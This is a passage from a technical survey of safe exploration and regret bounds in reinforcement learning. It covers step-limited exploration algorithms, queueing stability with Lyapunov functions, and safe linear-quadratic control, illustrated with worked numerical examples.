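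The safe equilibrium exploration algorithm repeats two steps. First, it computes the largest feasible zone that the current model allows. Then the agent tries everything in this zone, and the algorithm uses the results to rule out as many predictions as possible. Because the world is deterministic, the agent then knows exactly what each action in the zone does.

Outside the zone, the algorithm relies on a known limit L on how much the result can change between similar situations. Suppose an action took the agent to position 5, and L is 2. An action at a distance of 1 from the first must lead to a position between 3 and 7, even if the original model allowed anything from 0 to 10. If the danger begins at 8, the agent may now try this second action, provided it can stay safe starting from any position between 3 and 7. The result will narrow the predictions for actions further out.

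Yang and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Once the agent has the largest zone its model allows, the zone can grow only if the model improves for some action outside the zone, but the agent cannot collect data there.

They prove three main results about the algorithm:

- The sets of possible next states never grow from one round to the next.
- The feasible zone never shrinks.
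- If neither changes during a round, the process has reached an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest that the model allows and the model is the most precise that data from the zone allow.

With finitely many states and actions, the process reaches this equilibrium after a finite number of rounds. But the final zone may be smaller than the one an agent with a perfect model could use. Exploration also normally spreads from the edge of the known zone, so the agent may never reach a separate safe region.

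The agent never broke a constraint in tests on three small simulated systems. The last column shows how much of the largest truly safe zone the agent found.

| System | Rounds | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Object with controllable acceleration | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the pendulum result. The equilibrium itself may be small, or the algorithm may have stopped before reaching it. Finding every prediction that the data rule out is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm uses a simpler test that can miss some of them.

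Further tests show that exploration can stall suddenly. For the object with controllable acceleration, the true value of L is 1.73. The agent still found the whole zone with an estimate of 1.90, but only 1% of it with 2.00. It also found the whole zone when it initially knew the exact dynamics within a distance of 2 from the resting point, but less than 1% when it knew them only within a distance of 1. By contrast, making the initial model five times as uncertain elsewhere only increased the number of rounds from 8 to 11. For the pendulum, a smaller increase in initial uncertainty, from 3 to 4, cut the share of the zone it found from 52% to 10%.

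An agent with slightly too little knowledge may therefore stay near its starting point however long it runs. An engineer can't safely fix this by choosing a low L, because a value below the true one could rule out the correct prediction and make the agent unsafe. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate of L and lowering it gradually, using recorded data to estimate the true value.

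At the equilibrium, long plans inside the explored zone involve no model error, and uncertainty matters only outside that zone. This depends on the world being deterministic, since random disturbances would still add up over a long plan. The algorithm also assumes that the agent can start each trial in any state it chooses. Because the algorithm checks pairs of situations one by one, its computing time grows with at least the cube of the number of situations. Halving the grid spacing for position, speed and acceleration would give about eight times as many situations and require at least 500 times as much computation.

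## The cost of exploring only within a fixed number of steps

Safe equilibrium exploration stops where the agent's knowledge runs out. An engineer can also fix the boundary in advance by having the agent explore only what it can reach within L steps of its starting point. This makes exploration a finite task even in a very large or infinite world, but the agent will never find a reward beyond the limit.

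*Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs* (Lim and Auer, 2012) studies this task without rewards. A reset action returns the agent to its start state from anywhere. The agent has finitely many actions, but there may be infinitely many states. It has to learn a reliable route to every state in its neighbourhood, and it is judged by how few steps it needs to learn them.

A state is L-controllable if some policy reaches it from the start within L steps on average. This is different from being within L moves of the start. If every move fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was, a place five moves away takes ten steps on average. If an action takes the agent to one of six places at random, each is one move away, but reaching a particular one takes 11 steps on average because the agent has to reset and try again after every miss.

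### Why some short routes are too hard to learn

Lim and Auer showed that the number of steps needed to learn routes to all L-controllable states can grow exponentially with L. This is because the best route to such a state may lead through states that are not L-controllable, and the agent then has to learn what to do in those as well.

Suppose a maze begins with 20 forks in a row, each of which sends the agent left or right at random. The agent ends up in one of about a million rooms. Each room has two doors, one to the exit and one back to the start, and the correct door varies from room to room. An agent that knows the correct door in every room always reaches the exit in 21 steps. For L = 21, only 16 states are L-controllable: the start, the exit and the 14 places the agent can be in after one, two or three forks. But to learn to reach the exit in 21 steps, the agent has to visit about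 a million rooms.

Lim and Auer therefore require only the incrementally L-controllable states, which the agent can reach through states it has already mastered. The set begins with the start state. Another state joins if some policy reaches it within L steps on average and resets whenever the agent lands outside the set. This repeats until no more states join. The agent may still land outside by chance, but then it only has to reset. In the maze, this removes the exit and leaves the other 15 states.

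Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, proved that building the set in layers like this gives the same result as the original definition, which combined all possible orders of mastering the states. The set is finite even in an infinite world. Its size, S_L, depends on how the world branches:

| World | S_L | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 |
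|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2L + 1 | 11 | 21 | 41 |
| Square grid | 2L² + 2L + 1 | 61 | 221 | 841 |
| Binary tree | 2^(L+1) − 1 | 63 | 2,047 | about 2.1 million |

The figures assume that every move succeeds and that the agent starts in the middle of the line or grid, or at the root of the tree. If moves fail half the time, an agent with L = 10 is limited to the states in the column for L = 5. Raising L from 10 to 20 multiplies the number of states by roughly four on the grid and a thousand on the tree.

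### How an agent discovers, tests and accepts states

Gajane, Auer and Ortner describe an algorithm called META-EXPLORE in *Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms*. The algorithm keeps a list of known states, to which the agent has a good enough route, and a list of candidates. At first, only the start state is known.

Whenever a state becomes known, the agent travels there repeatedly to discover its neighbours. It tries each action L · log(8ALK²/δ) times, where A is the number of actions, K the number of known states and δ the accepted probability that the algorithm fails. With L = 10, four actions, 50 known states and δ = 0.1, the agent tries each action 159 times. Every new state it finds becomes a candidate. If an action leads to a neighbour with probability 1/10, the chance of missing that neighbour in 159 tries is about 1 in 19 million. The agent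 doesn't need to find rarer neighbours, because a state takes more than L steps to reach on average if no known state leads to it with a probability of at least 1/L.

The agent then picks a candidate and tests it by running an ordinary learning algorithm. Each step costs 1 until the agent reaches the candidate, and the agent must reset whenever it lands in any other unknown state. The test lasts for a set number of trips. The agent rejects the candidate if the trips average clearly more than L steps or if too many are very long.

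Otherwise it accepts the candidate as known and explores its neighbours. Previously rejected neighbours of known states become candidates again, because the new state may have opened a shorter route to them. The algorithm stops when no candidates are left. Gajane and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent can then reach every incrementally L-controllable state in at most (1 + ε)L steps on average, where ε is the chosen accuracy. Any learner with a suitable no-regret guarantee can run the tests. They take this as proof that such learners have to explore, at least implicitly.

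L limits how much the agent has to learn, but it does not make exploration safe. The agent tries every action in every known state many times and relies on the reset to bring it back, so it would step off a cliff one step from the start under any limit. A robot without a dependable reset would also need a safety rule, such as one that allows it to enter only states from which it can return.

### How many steps exploration takes

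Later algorithms need fewer steps and find better routes. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) presents DisCo, which builds a model of the known states and always adds the candidate that looks easiest to reach. At the end it recalculates all routes, since states added late may offer shortcuts to earlier ones. LAE, by Chen and colleagues, adds a whole layer of states at a time and adjusts how much data it collects to what its estimates require.

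The table omits constants and logarithms and gives all errors as fractions of L. R is the length of the best route inside the region of incrementally L-controllable states. G is the largest number of states in this region that a single action can lead to. Strictly speaking, most of the bounds count the states within (1 + ε)L steps instead of L. The example is a grid with L = 10, ε = 0.05 and five actions, including the reset. Every move succeeds, so S_L = 221 and G = 1.

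| Algorithm | Exploration steps | Guaranteed route length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UcbExplore, by Lim and Auer (2012) | L³ · S_L · A/ε³ | (1 + ε)L | 8.8 billion |
| DisCo (2020) | L³ · S_L · G · A/ε² | R + εL | 440 million |
| VALAE (2022) | L · S_2L · A/ε² | R + εL | 17 million |
| META-EXPLORE with the learner UCRL2 (2023) | L³ · S_L⁴ · A³/ε⁴ | (1 + ε)L | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| LAE (2023) | L · S_L · G · A/ε² | (1 + ε)R | 4.4 million |
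| Lower bound for any algorithm (2022) | L · S_L · A/ε² | (1 + ε)L | 4.4 million |

The guarantees differ most for states close to the start. With L = 100 and ε = 0.05, UcbExplore may return a route of 105 steps to a state that is 2 steps away. DisCo's route takes at most 7 steps and LAE's at most 2.1.

VALAE's bound depends on the number of states within twice the limit L. In the binary tree with L = 10, about 2.1 million states are within 20 steps, compared with 2,047 within 10. Chen and colleagues include an additional factor G in UcbExplore's bound, but Gajane and colleagues, who include one of UcbExplore's inventors, give the bound without G.

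The table shows only the terms that dominate when ε is very small. LAE's full bound also contains the term L³ · S_L³ · A, which comes to 54 billion in the example. This is about 12,000 times the figure in the table. The term in the table is larger only when ε is below about 1/2,200. At ordinary levels of accuracy, the bounds therefore don't show which algorithm is fastest.

Tarbouriech and colleagues compared DisCo with an improved version of UcbExplore in a small world with six incrementally controllable states and L = 4.5. They left out the constants and logarithms that the proofs require, which lowered the number of steps needed. When routes had to be accurate to within 0.1 steps, DisCo needed 374,000 steps and UcbExplore 5.1 million. When they had to be accurate to within 0.8 steps, DisCo needed 9,900 and UcbExplore 21,000.

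### A gap in the proof for infinite worlds

Lim and Auer stated their result for infinite state spaces, but Tarbouriech and colleagues report a gap in the proof, which Lim and Auer acknowledged. The proof has to show that all the agent's estimates are accurate at once. Each estimate has a small chance of being badly wrong, and the proof adds up these chances over the states that the agent considers. The agent considers finitely many states in any one run, but which ones depends on chance, so the sum would have to cover every state it might have considered, and an infinite state space can have infinitely many of these.

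DisCo avoids the problem by assuming that the number of states S is finite and has a known upper limit. Its bound grows only with the logarithm of S, which is about 230 even for 10¹⁰⁰ states, so the assumption is mild for finite environments, but it excludes those with infinitely many states.

Chen and colleagues closed the gap in 2023. Their agent estimates how long it takes to reach each newly found state and keeps only those that seem close enough as candidates. It then discards the data it used to choose them, so that the choice can't bias later estimates. It also guesses how many states the region contains and doubles the guess whenever it finds more. The resulting bound depends on the logarithm of the number of states in the region instead of on log S. But the algorithm collects more data to make up for not knowing S. With a known upper limit on S, the 54 billion in the grid example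 would fall to about 240 million.

### Changing worlds and softer limits

*Autonomous exploration for navigating in non-stationary CMPs* (Gajane, Ortner and colleagues, 2019) extends the task to worlds whose transition probabilities change abruptly. The agent keeps repeating its exploration to check what it has learned. It drops states whose routes fail too often and adds states that have become reachable. If too many of these repeat explorations fail to finish in the expected time, the agent starts again from the beginning. The number of steps at which it lacks up-to-date routes grows at most with the square of the number of changes.

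More recent work has moved away from a fixed radius. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) finds that when an agent has limited time, the best exploration policy has to change during the run, because some states, such as those the agent can't leave, restrict what it can still learn. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) trains language-model agents to explore before they start a task by rewarding them for finding important states and objects. This training consistently helped the agents, whereas exploring without it could make them worse at the task.

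Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, give each possible goal a score that combines distance and novelty:

score = (expected value of γ^k) / n,

where k is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal and n is the number of times it has already been there or nearby. A goal that the agent can't reach has a score of 0, however new it is. The discount factor acts as a soft version of L. Suppose one goal is 10 steps away and has had four visits, and another is 50 steps away and has had one. At γ = 0.99, the scores are 0.23 and 0.61, so the agent heads for the distant goal. At γ = 0.9, they are 0.087 and 0.005, and it stays close to home.

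In twelve of thirteen simulated environments, SUN covered more ground than both earlier goal-selection methods it was compared with, though some of the differences were tiny. It has no guarantee on the number of steps it needs. For a theoretical analysis, Yang and colleagues considered a variant that only selects goals it has already seen a path to. At the beginning, the only such goal is the start state, so the agent never moves. They conclude that a proof would require an explicit way of exploring outwards, as in Lim and Auer's algorithm.

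### What a fixed limit costs in reward

Suppose the best policy within the limit earns 0.9 per step, and a reward of 1 per step is available just beyond it. However well the agent learns, it earns at least 0.1 less per step than it could without the limit, or 100,000 less over a million steps. With a fixed limit L, its regret therefore grows linearly with the number of steps T.

A larger limit reduces this loss but takes longer to explore. The following toy model, which is purely an illustration, shows the trade-off. The best policy overall earns 1 per step. The agent earns nothing while it explores, which takes L · S_L steps. After that, it loses 1/L per step, so a larger limit brings better rewards within reach. Its regret is

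Regret(T) = L · S_L + (T − L · S_L)/L.

On the square grid with T = 10⁶, this gives:

| L | Lost while exploring | Lost afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 305 | 199,939 | 200,244 |
| 10 | 2,210 | 99,779 | 101,989 |
| 20 | 16,820 | 49,159 | 65,979 |
| 40 | 131,240 | 21,719 | 152,959 |

The best limit on the grid is 20, with a regret of about 66,000. On the binary tree it is 9 or 10, and the regret is just under 120,000. An agent on the tree with L = 20 would need 42 million steps to explore, so it would still be exploring when the run ended.

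A longer run justifies a larger limit, but much less so on the tree:

| World | Best L, T = 10⁶ | Share of reward lost | Best L, T = 10⁹ | Share of reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 63 | 2.4% | 630 | 0.24% |
| Square grid | 20 | 6.6% | 114 | 1.2% |
| Binary tree | 9 or 10 | 12% | 17 | 6.3% |

The model's estimate of exploration time is optimistic because it omits the factor of A/ε² that appears in the lower bound in the earlier table. This factor is 2,000 for five actions and ε = 0.05. If exploring the grid took 2,000 times as long, the best limit for a million steps would fall from 20 to 3, and the regret would rise to about 433,000.

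The assumption that the loss shrinks smoothly as 1/L matters just as much. If the only good reward were 50 steps away, every limit below 50 would be equally useless. An engineer who raised L from 10 to 40 would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that there was no good reward further out.

### Which policy to compare the agent with

The toy model measures regret against the best policy overall. The guarantees for DisCo and LAE instead compare each route with the best one inside the permitted region. Tarbouriech et al. and Chen et al. justify this on the grounds that learning to match the best route overall may require exponentially many steps, as in the maze.

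In the small world where Tarbouriech and colleagues tested DisCo, the fastest way to one of the states takes 2 steps, through one of six places that the agent reaches at random. None of these places is 4.5-controllable, so they lie outside the region, and the best route inside it takes 4 steps. DisCo always found the 4-step route, which is correct by its own standard but takes twice as long as necessary. The shortcut would have been easy to learn, because every ordinary action in the six places leads to the goal, but the incremental definition excludes it.

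Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, use the stricter comparison. Their algorithm, AdaGoal, has to find nearly the best route overall to every L-controllable state. With the error again measured as a fraction of L, it needs about L · S · A/ε² steps, which they prove is close to the minimum. But S counts every state in the world, including those the agent has no reason to visit. In the maze, S is about two million, though the agent needs routes to only 16 of those states. In an infinite world, the bound is useless unless the world has additional known structure. AdaGoal also depends on the reset, without which the same task can take exponentially more steps.

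Safety researchers have another reason to prefer the narrower comparison. The best policy overall may take risks that the agent should not, so comparing a cautious agent with it treats caution as a failure. Wendl and colleagues, for example, use the best policy that stays within the harm budget as their benchmark. Work on mentors uses neither benchmark and measures regret against the mentor instead.

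The narrower benchmark is a fair way to compare two learners with the same limit, since neither can explore beyond it, but it cannot help an engineer choose the limit. In the toy model, regret against the best policy inside the region is what the agent loses while exploring that region. On the grid, this is 16,820 for L = 20 and 5 for L = 1, so the agent with L = 1 looks better. Regret against the overall benchmark also includes what each agent loses because of its limit, which is 49,159 for L = 20 and 999,995 for L = 1.

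## Regret when the state space has no bound

A step limit makes exploration finite, but some systems have no natural step limit. The queue at a help desk can always grow by another customer, and a drone can always drift another metre off course. An agent in such a system cannot try every action in every state, so we need some other reason to expect that it can learn enough.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

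Auer and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the regret of every learning algorithm is at least of order

√(D · S · A · T),

where D is the diameter, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Suppose D is 10 and the agent has 50,000 states, two actions and a run of a million steps. D · S · A is then also a million, and so is the square root. With rewards between 0 and 1, a million is all the agent could ever earn. Leaving out constants, no algorithm can promise more than that the agent will not lose everything. Actual guarantees are far looser. The one for UCRL2, the optimistic learner that Auer and colleagues analysed, comes to nearly 100 billion in this example.

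*Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi, 2023) quotes the exact lower bound, 0.015√(DSAT). It applies if there are at least ten states and ten actions, D is at least 20 · log_A S, and T is at least D · S · A. With ten actions, 10,000 states and a diameter of 80, every algorithm therefore loses at least 120,000 in some world over 8 million steps. With 100,000 states and a diameter of 100, it loses at least 1.5 million over 100 million steps. Both losses are 1.5% of the run. If the number of states has no limit, such worlds exist for ever longer runs, so no algorithm can guarantee that this percentage will shrink unless it can rule them out.

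Ortner and Ryabko (2012), in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, rule them out by assuming smoothness. Nearby states have similar rewards and transition probabilities, and the agent can repair its errors, in the sense that starting from a bad state costs at most a fixed total amount. The states fill an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The agent cuts each side into k parts and treats each of the kⁿ cells as a single state. Ignoring the differences within cells costs about T/k, and learning about all the cells costs about kⁿ√T. The two are equal when k = T^(1/(2n+2)), which gives regret of order

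T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

With three dimensions and a million steps, k is between 5 and 6 and the regret is about 178,000, or 18% of the number of steps. The mentor method by Plaut and colleagues has the same regret exponent.

The cube contains infinitely many states, but its size is limited, so finitely many cells can cover it. An unbounded line would need infinitely many cells, however large they were. Something must also keep the agent in a limited part of the line, and in most of the research this is stability.

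### Stability as the safety condition

At each step in an example queue, a customer arrives with probability 0.4, the server finishes with one with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing changes. The load is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the two probabilities were reversed, the queue would grow by 0.1 customers per step on average and reach about 1,000 after 10,000 steps, although no single step would look like an accident.

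*Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the danger of instability with the usual safety constraints, which apply to individual states or to expected total cost. It calls a policy stable if its long-run average cost is finite, where the cost is typically the distance from a desired state such as an empty queue.

A Lyapunov function measures how far the system is from its calm region. Under a stable policy, the function's value falls on average whenever the system is outside that region. The number of customers works as a Lyapunov function for the queue with load 0.8. It falls by 0.1 per step on average while anyone is waiting, so a queue of 50 takes about 500 steps to clear.

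This pull towards the calm region makes long queues rare. At a load of ρ, the long-run probability of finding n or more customers is ρⁿ:

| Load | Average number of customers | Probability of 50 or more | Length with probability below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.00001 | 62 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.08 | 270 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.61 | 1,375 |

At a load of 0.8, an agent that knows how to handle queues of up to 61 customers knows almost everything that affects its average reward. Only a finite number of the infinitely many states matter much, but that number can be very large. Ten such queues have 62¹⁰ combinations of lengths, or nearly 10¹⁸.

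The diameter is misleading in a system like this because it includes the time to reach states that the agent has no reason to visit. If the load cannot rise above 0.8 under any policy, an empty queue takes about 3.5 million steps on average to reach 50 customers. The general lower bound covers environments in which the agent has to make trips of that length to learn something important, which it doesn't have to do in a queue.

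Stability also lets an agent recover from mistakes. *A Parameter-Free Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy for Queueing Bandits* (2026) studies an agent that must find the best of several servers. At any moment, the excess length of its queue is at most the service it has lost in the current busy period, so mistakes from earlier busy periods no longer matter. The total excess over a run stays bounded only under further conditions, and every policy can incur regret proportional to T if one of them fails. For example, if exactly one customer arrives at each step and the best server handles exactly one, the queue has no spare capacity, and a single wasted step leaves an extra customer waiting for the rest of the run.

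A stable policy may not be safe enough. If a waiting room must hold fewer than 50 people, a policy with a load of 0.8 breaks that limit on about 14 steps in a million. A policy with a load of 0.95 is also stable, but breaks it on about 77,000 steps in a million.

### Learning inside a box

*RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) lets the agent learn inside a finite box and uses a known stabilizing policy outside it. The agent controls a network of queues and tries to keep the total number of waiting jobs low. The box contains all states in which no queue is longer than U. In some episodes, the agent acts at random inside the box to collect data. In the others, it follows the policy that looks best in a model where full queues turn new jobs away, but only in a region slightly smaller than the box. The stabilizing policy takes over whenever the queues leave that region. The kth episode is random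 with probability proportional to 1/√k, so random episodes become rarer.

The proof needs three assumptions besides the known policy. The best policy for the box must itself pull the queues back towards zero. Some policy must be able to move between any two states in the box in time at most polynomial in the distance between them, which replaces the usual assumption of a finite diameter. Small errors in the estimated probabilities must not change which policy is best.

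Under these assumptions, the average backlog in late episodes exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times U^c/e^U, where the power c depends on the system. If c is 3, this expression is 0.045 for U = 10 and 0.00002 for U = 20. The bound shrinks quickly because the best policy almost never goes near the edge of the box. In the toy model of a step limit, good rewards could lie just beyond the limit, so the loss fell only as 1/L.

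The guarantee does not cover the jobs that wait longer while the agent is learning. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the same limit holds for the average over the whole run. With a fixed U, the remaining gap also adds up, so regret may still grow in proportion to T, though very slowly.

In a simulation with two queues and one server, the stabilizing policy was to serve the longer queue. RL-QN reduced the average backlog to 2.38 jobs with U = 5 and to 2.24 with U = 10, but raising U to 20 did not reduce it further. At U = 8, the backlog was 23% lower than under the stabilizing policy alone, and RL-QN used 17% more computing time. With ten queues, the average backlog was 7.6 under the stabilizing policy and about 6 under RL-QN, which is close to the optimum. A box with U = 10 has 26 billion states in that case, too many for ordinary planning, so Liu and colleagues relied on a known result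 that the server should always pick the non-empty queue with the highest success rate. The agent then only had to estimate ten rates, but few networks have such a simple solution.

*Drift Plus Optimistic Penalty* (2025) bounds regret over the whole run for a policy that routes jobs through a network with unknown arrival rates and transmission costs. The policy needs only the current queue lengths and the costs it has observed. Its regret is of order √T · log T, which improves on the T^(2/3) of an earlier version. If constants are ignored, the new bound is lower only for runs of more than about 24 million steps.

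Low regret doesn't guarantee short queues, since the optimal policy may have long queues too. *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* (2025) therefore measures policies against an empty queue, which gives a direct bound on how many jobs pile up.

### Queues that cannot grow without limit

Some queues stay short without a stabilizing policy. Anselmi and colleagues study a processor whose speed is chosen at each step, with an objective that penalizes energy use and each missed deadline. Jobs leave when they miss their deadlines, so the queue would stay limited even if the processor never ran, and running it only makes long queues less likely. The number of jobs changes by at most one per step, so it is a birth-and-death process.

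The diameter here grows at least as fast as S^(S−2), which is 10⁸ for ten states and more than 10²³ for twenty. Anselmi and colleagues nevertheless prove that a slightly modified UCRL2 has expected regret of at most

19√(E · A · T · log(2AT)) + a second term that eventually grows only as T^(1/4), apart from logarithms.

E depends on how often the queue would have each length if the processor never worked, not on the number of states. If rewards are at most 1 and an average of about r jobs would be waiting if the processor never worked, E is at most 60e^(2r)(1 + r²). The agent must know which transitions are possible and know upper limits on the rates at which jobs arrive and expire.

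The proof works because the agent visits some states far more often than others. A state it almost never visits contributes almost nothing to the average reward, so a poor estimate of that state adds little regret.

The result is mainly of theoretical interest. With two actions and r = 1, the first term is smaller than the largest possible loss only in runs of more than about 11 million steps. With r = 5, the run must be longer than about 700 billion steps. The second term contains the square of the diameter, about 10¹⁶ for ten states, so it is far larger than the first in any realistic run. Anselmi and colleagues point out that standard learners often work well on queues in practice. Their theorem offers an explanation for this, but not a usable limit on regret.

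*Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control* (Weber, Bušić and Zhu, 2024) gets a more practical bound by assuming that the agent knows more. The agent decides which jobs to admit to a queue with several servers and room for at most B jobs. It knows the service rate, the reward for each class of job and the cost of waiting, so it only has to learn how often jobs of each class arrive. It can learn this from every arrival, whether the queue is long or short, so it doesn't have to visit particular states.

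With m classes of job, the expected regret is of order

B · log T + √(m · T · log T).

Ignoring constants, the first part is about 700 and the second about 5,300 for two classes, T = 10⁶ and B = 50. The size of the queue therefore has little effect in a long run. If there are as many servers as places in the queue, the bound does not depend on the queue's size.

Weber and colleagues tested their algorithm on a queue with five servers, two classes of job, and room for 20 or 50 jobs. They varied the service rate so that the system was overloaded, exactly balanced or underloaded, and ran each version 100 times. Their algorithm had lower regret than four general-purpose learners, including UCRL2, and the advantage was larger with room for 50 jobs. The exception was an overloaded queue with room for 20, where one competitor did better early on. Weber and colleagues suspect that their optimistic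 agent overestimated the arrival rate and rejected too many jobs at first. Every algorithm with a known regret bound had regret far below that bound.

### Acting on a randomly drawn model

*Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Adler and Subramanian, 2024) proves a regret bound for a broad class of systems with infinitely many states. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a model of the system from its current probability distribution and follows the best policy for that model, much as Kosoy's agent does with its hypotheses. The episode ends when it has lasted longer than the previous one, or when the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state has more than doubled. The agent then keeps the same policy until all queues are empty before drawing a new model.

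Waiting for the queues to empty lets each new policy start from a familiar state, but this works only if the queues do empty. Adler and Subramanian therefore assume that the best policy for any model in the distribution is stable under every other model, with a common minimum speed of return. They warn that recovering from an unstable policy can be a problem, because the expected time to return can be infinite in an infinite state space.

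Under this assumption, the longest queue in a run of T steps grows only as a power of log T, and typically as log T itself. In the queue with a load of 0.8, a run of a trillion steps would take the agent to lengths only about twice as great as a run of a million. For n queues whose total length can increase by at most J per step, the regret is of order

n · Jⁿ · √(A · T),

leaving out logarithms. The factor n · Jⁿ is only 2 for two queues with J = 1, but it is 10,240 for ten queues with J = 2. The bound is also an average over the initial distribution, so regret may be much higher in a world that the agent considered unlikely. And the agent needs a way to find the best policy for any model it draws, which is difficult for many networks. Adler and Subramanian show that a weaker version works, where the agent looks for the best policy in a simpler class. They check their assumptions for two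 systems, one in which a fast and a slow server share a queue and one in which each of two servers has its own.

### Rewarding an agent for stability

Pavse and colleagues start their agent with random actions instead of a stable policy, and it learns with neural networks in a single run without resets. They found that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, failed in this setting when trained only to minimize queue lengths. About 40% of its actions served an empty queue while customers waited in another. A single bad action often has no visible effect because queues also grow and shrink by chance. By the time the effect is clear, the queues may be far longer than any the network has trained on.

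The STOP method adds the change in a Lyapunov function to the agent's cost at each step. If the function is the sum of the cubed queue lengths, growth from 1 to 2 customers adds 7 to the cost, and growth from 10 to 11 adds 331. The sum of these changes depends only on the first and last states. If the queues stay short enough under every optimal policy, the extra cost therefore cancels out over a long run and doesn't alter which policies are best. STOP also feeds the network the logarithm of each queue length, so the input for 10,000 customers is only about four times the input for 10.

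In six simulated queueing problems, with 20 trials each, ordinary PPO was always unstable. STOP matched or beat MaxWeight, a standard queueing rule that uses some knowledge of the true probabilities, in four of the six. In one problem with a very high load, all the methods were unstable. Removing STOP's extra cost made the agent unstable, and removing its logarithms made it do much worse. The third power worked reasonably well everywhere, while the first and fifth powers did well in only two or three problems.

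These results show that an agent can often learn to be stable from scratch in simulation. But STOP has no regret bound, and nothing limits how long the queues can become before the agent learns to control them.

### Linear systems with safety limits

In linear-quadratic control, the state can be any number, or several, and changes according to

next state = a · x + b · u + noise,

where x is the current state and u is the control. The agent doesn't know a or b. At each step it pays a cost proportional to x² plus another proportional to u², so it tries to stay near zero without much effort. Without safety constraints, the best possible regret is of order √T. With constraints at every step, the best bound was of order T^(2/3) until recently. Over a million steps, that is the difference between 1,000 and 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

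Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, closed this gap for systems with one control and one state variable, such as the temperature of a room. They require the expected next state to stay within fixed limits, because unbounded noise can push the actual state outside them under any controller. They compare the agent with controllers that set u = −Kx, for a constant K, unless that would put the expected next state outside the limits, in which case they change u just enough to keep it inside. For example, if a = b = 1, the expected next state is x + u. With K = 0.3, an upper limit of 3 and x = 5, the usual control is −1.5, which gives an expected next state of 3.5. The corrected control is −2, which lowers it to 3.

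Such corrections can help the agent learn. While u = −0.3x, the agent observes only the combined effect a − 0.3b and cannot estimate a and b separately. A correction breaks the fixed ratio between u and x. Schiffer and Janson prove that the limits are either tight enough to speed up learning or so loose that the problem is almost unconstrained. In both cases, the regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

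It was unclear whether their approach could work in several dimensions. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) reaches the same order of regret in any number of dimensions with a different method. Each constraint must hold with probability at least 1 − δ at every step. The agent starts with a known safe controller. It calculates the best policy under optimistic estimates of the dynamics, then moves that policy towards the safe one until it meets the constraints even under a pessimistic estimate.

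Suppose the state must stay below 3 with probability 99%. If the noise is normally distributed, the state's variance can be at most about 1.66. If the pessimistic estimate of the variance is 1 for the safe controller and 3 for the optimistic policy, the agent can aim for a mixture that is 33% optimistic. As its estimates improve, it can move closer to the optimistic policy. It changes the mixture slowly so that the actual variance stays close to the target at every step.

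The safe controller must stabilize the system and meet the constraints with some margin. A smaller margin may make the constant in the regret bound larger. The bound holds only for sufficiently long runs. With δ = 0.01, the system may still violate each constraint on an average of 10,000 steps per million.

### Where the stability comes from

A cautious agent in an unbounded system must first find out which policies are stable, but most of these guarantees assume it already knows. RL-QN and the method by Hutchinson and colleagues start with a stabilizing policy. Adler and Subramanian assume that every policy the agent might try is stable. These assumptions rule out traps, much as a finite diameter does in a finite state space. An agent that had to establish stability by experiment could face the Heaven or Hell problem again, with endless drift as the trap.

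For many queues, this objection has a good answer, because some stabilizing rules need no knowledge of the system's rates. When one server handles two queues, serving the longer one is stable whenever

(arrival rate 1)/(success rate 1) + (arrival rate 2)/(success rate 2) < 1.

The rule depends only on the queue lengths. If arrivals are too frequent for it to keep the queues stable, no other policy can do so either, so the agent loses nothing by relying on it. Liu and colleagues list similar rules for routing, switching and inventory control. But these rules come from decades of research on particular kinds of network, and Liu and colleagues leave open what an agent should do when it starts without a stable policy.

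An agent could also try a new policy, watch the queue and return to the old policy if the queue grows. Suppose the queue grows by 0.1 customers per step under the new policy and shrinks by 0.1 under the old one. After about 800 steps, the expected growth of 80 customers is three times the typical random fluctuation, so the agent can be fairly sure that the new policy is unstable. Clearing the queue under the old policy takes another 800 steps. The extra waiting adds up to about 64,000 customer-steps (one customer-step is one person waiting for one step). If the queue grows and shrinks by only 0.01 per step, the agent needs about 81,000 steps to notice, and the total rises to about 66 million customer-steps. A slightly unstable policy can therefore do more harm than a plainly bad one, because it takes much longer to detect.

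This approach depends on the queue growing at a steady rate. In a linear system with a = 1.1, deviations grow exponentially unless the agent corrects them, and a drone 1 centimetre off course would be about 140 metres off after 100 steps. An agent that needed 800 steps to recognize an unstable policy would notice far too late, so it needs a stabilizing controller from the start much more than the queue's agent does.
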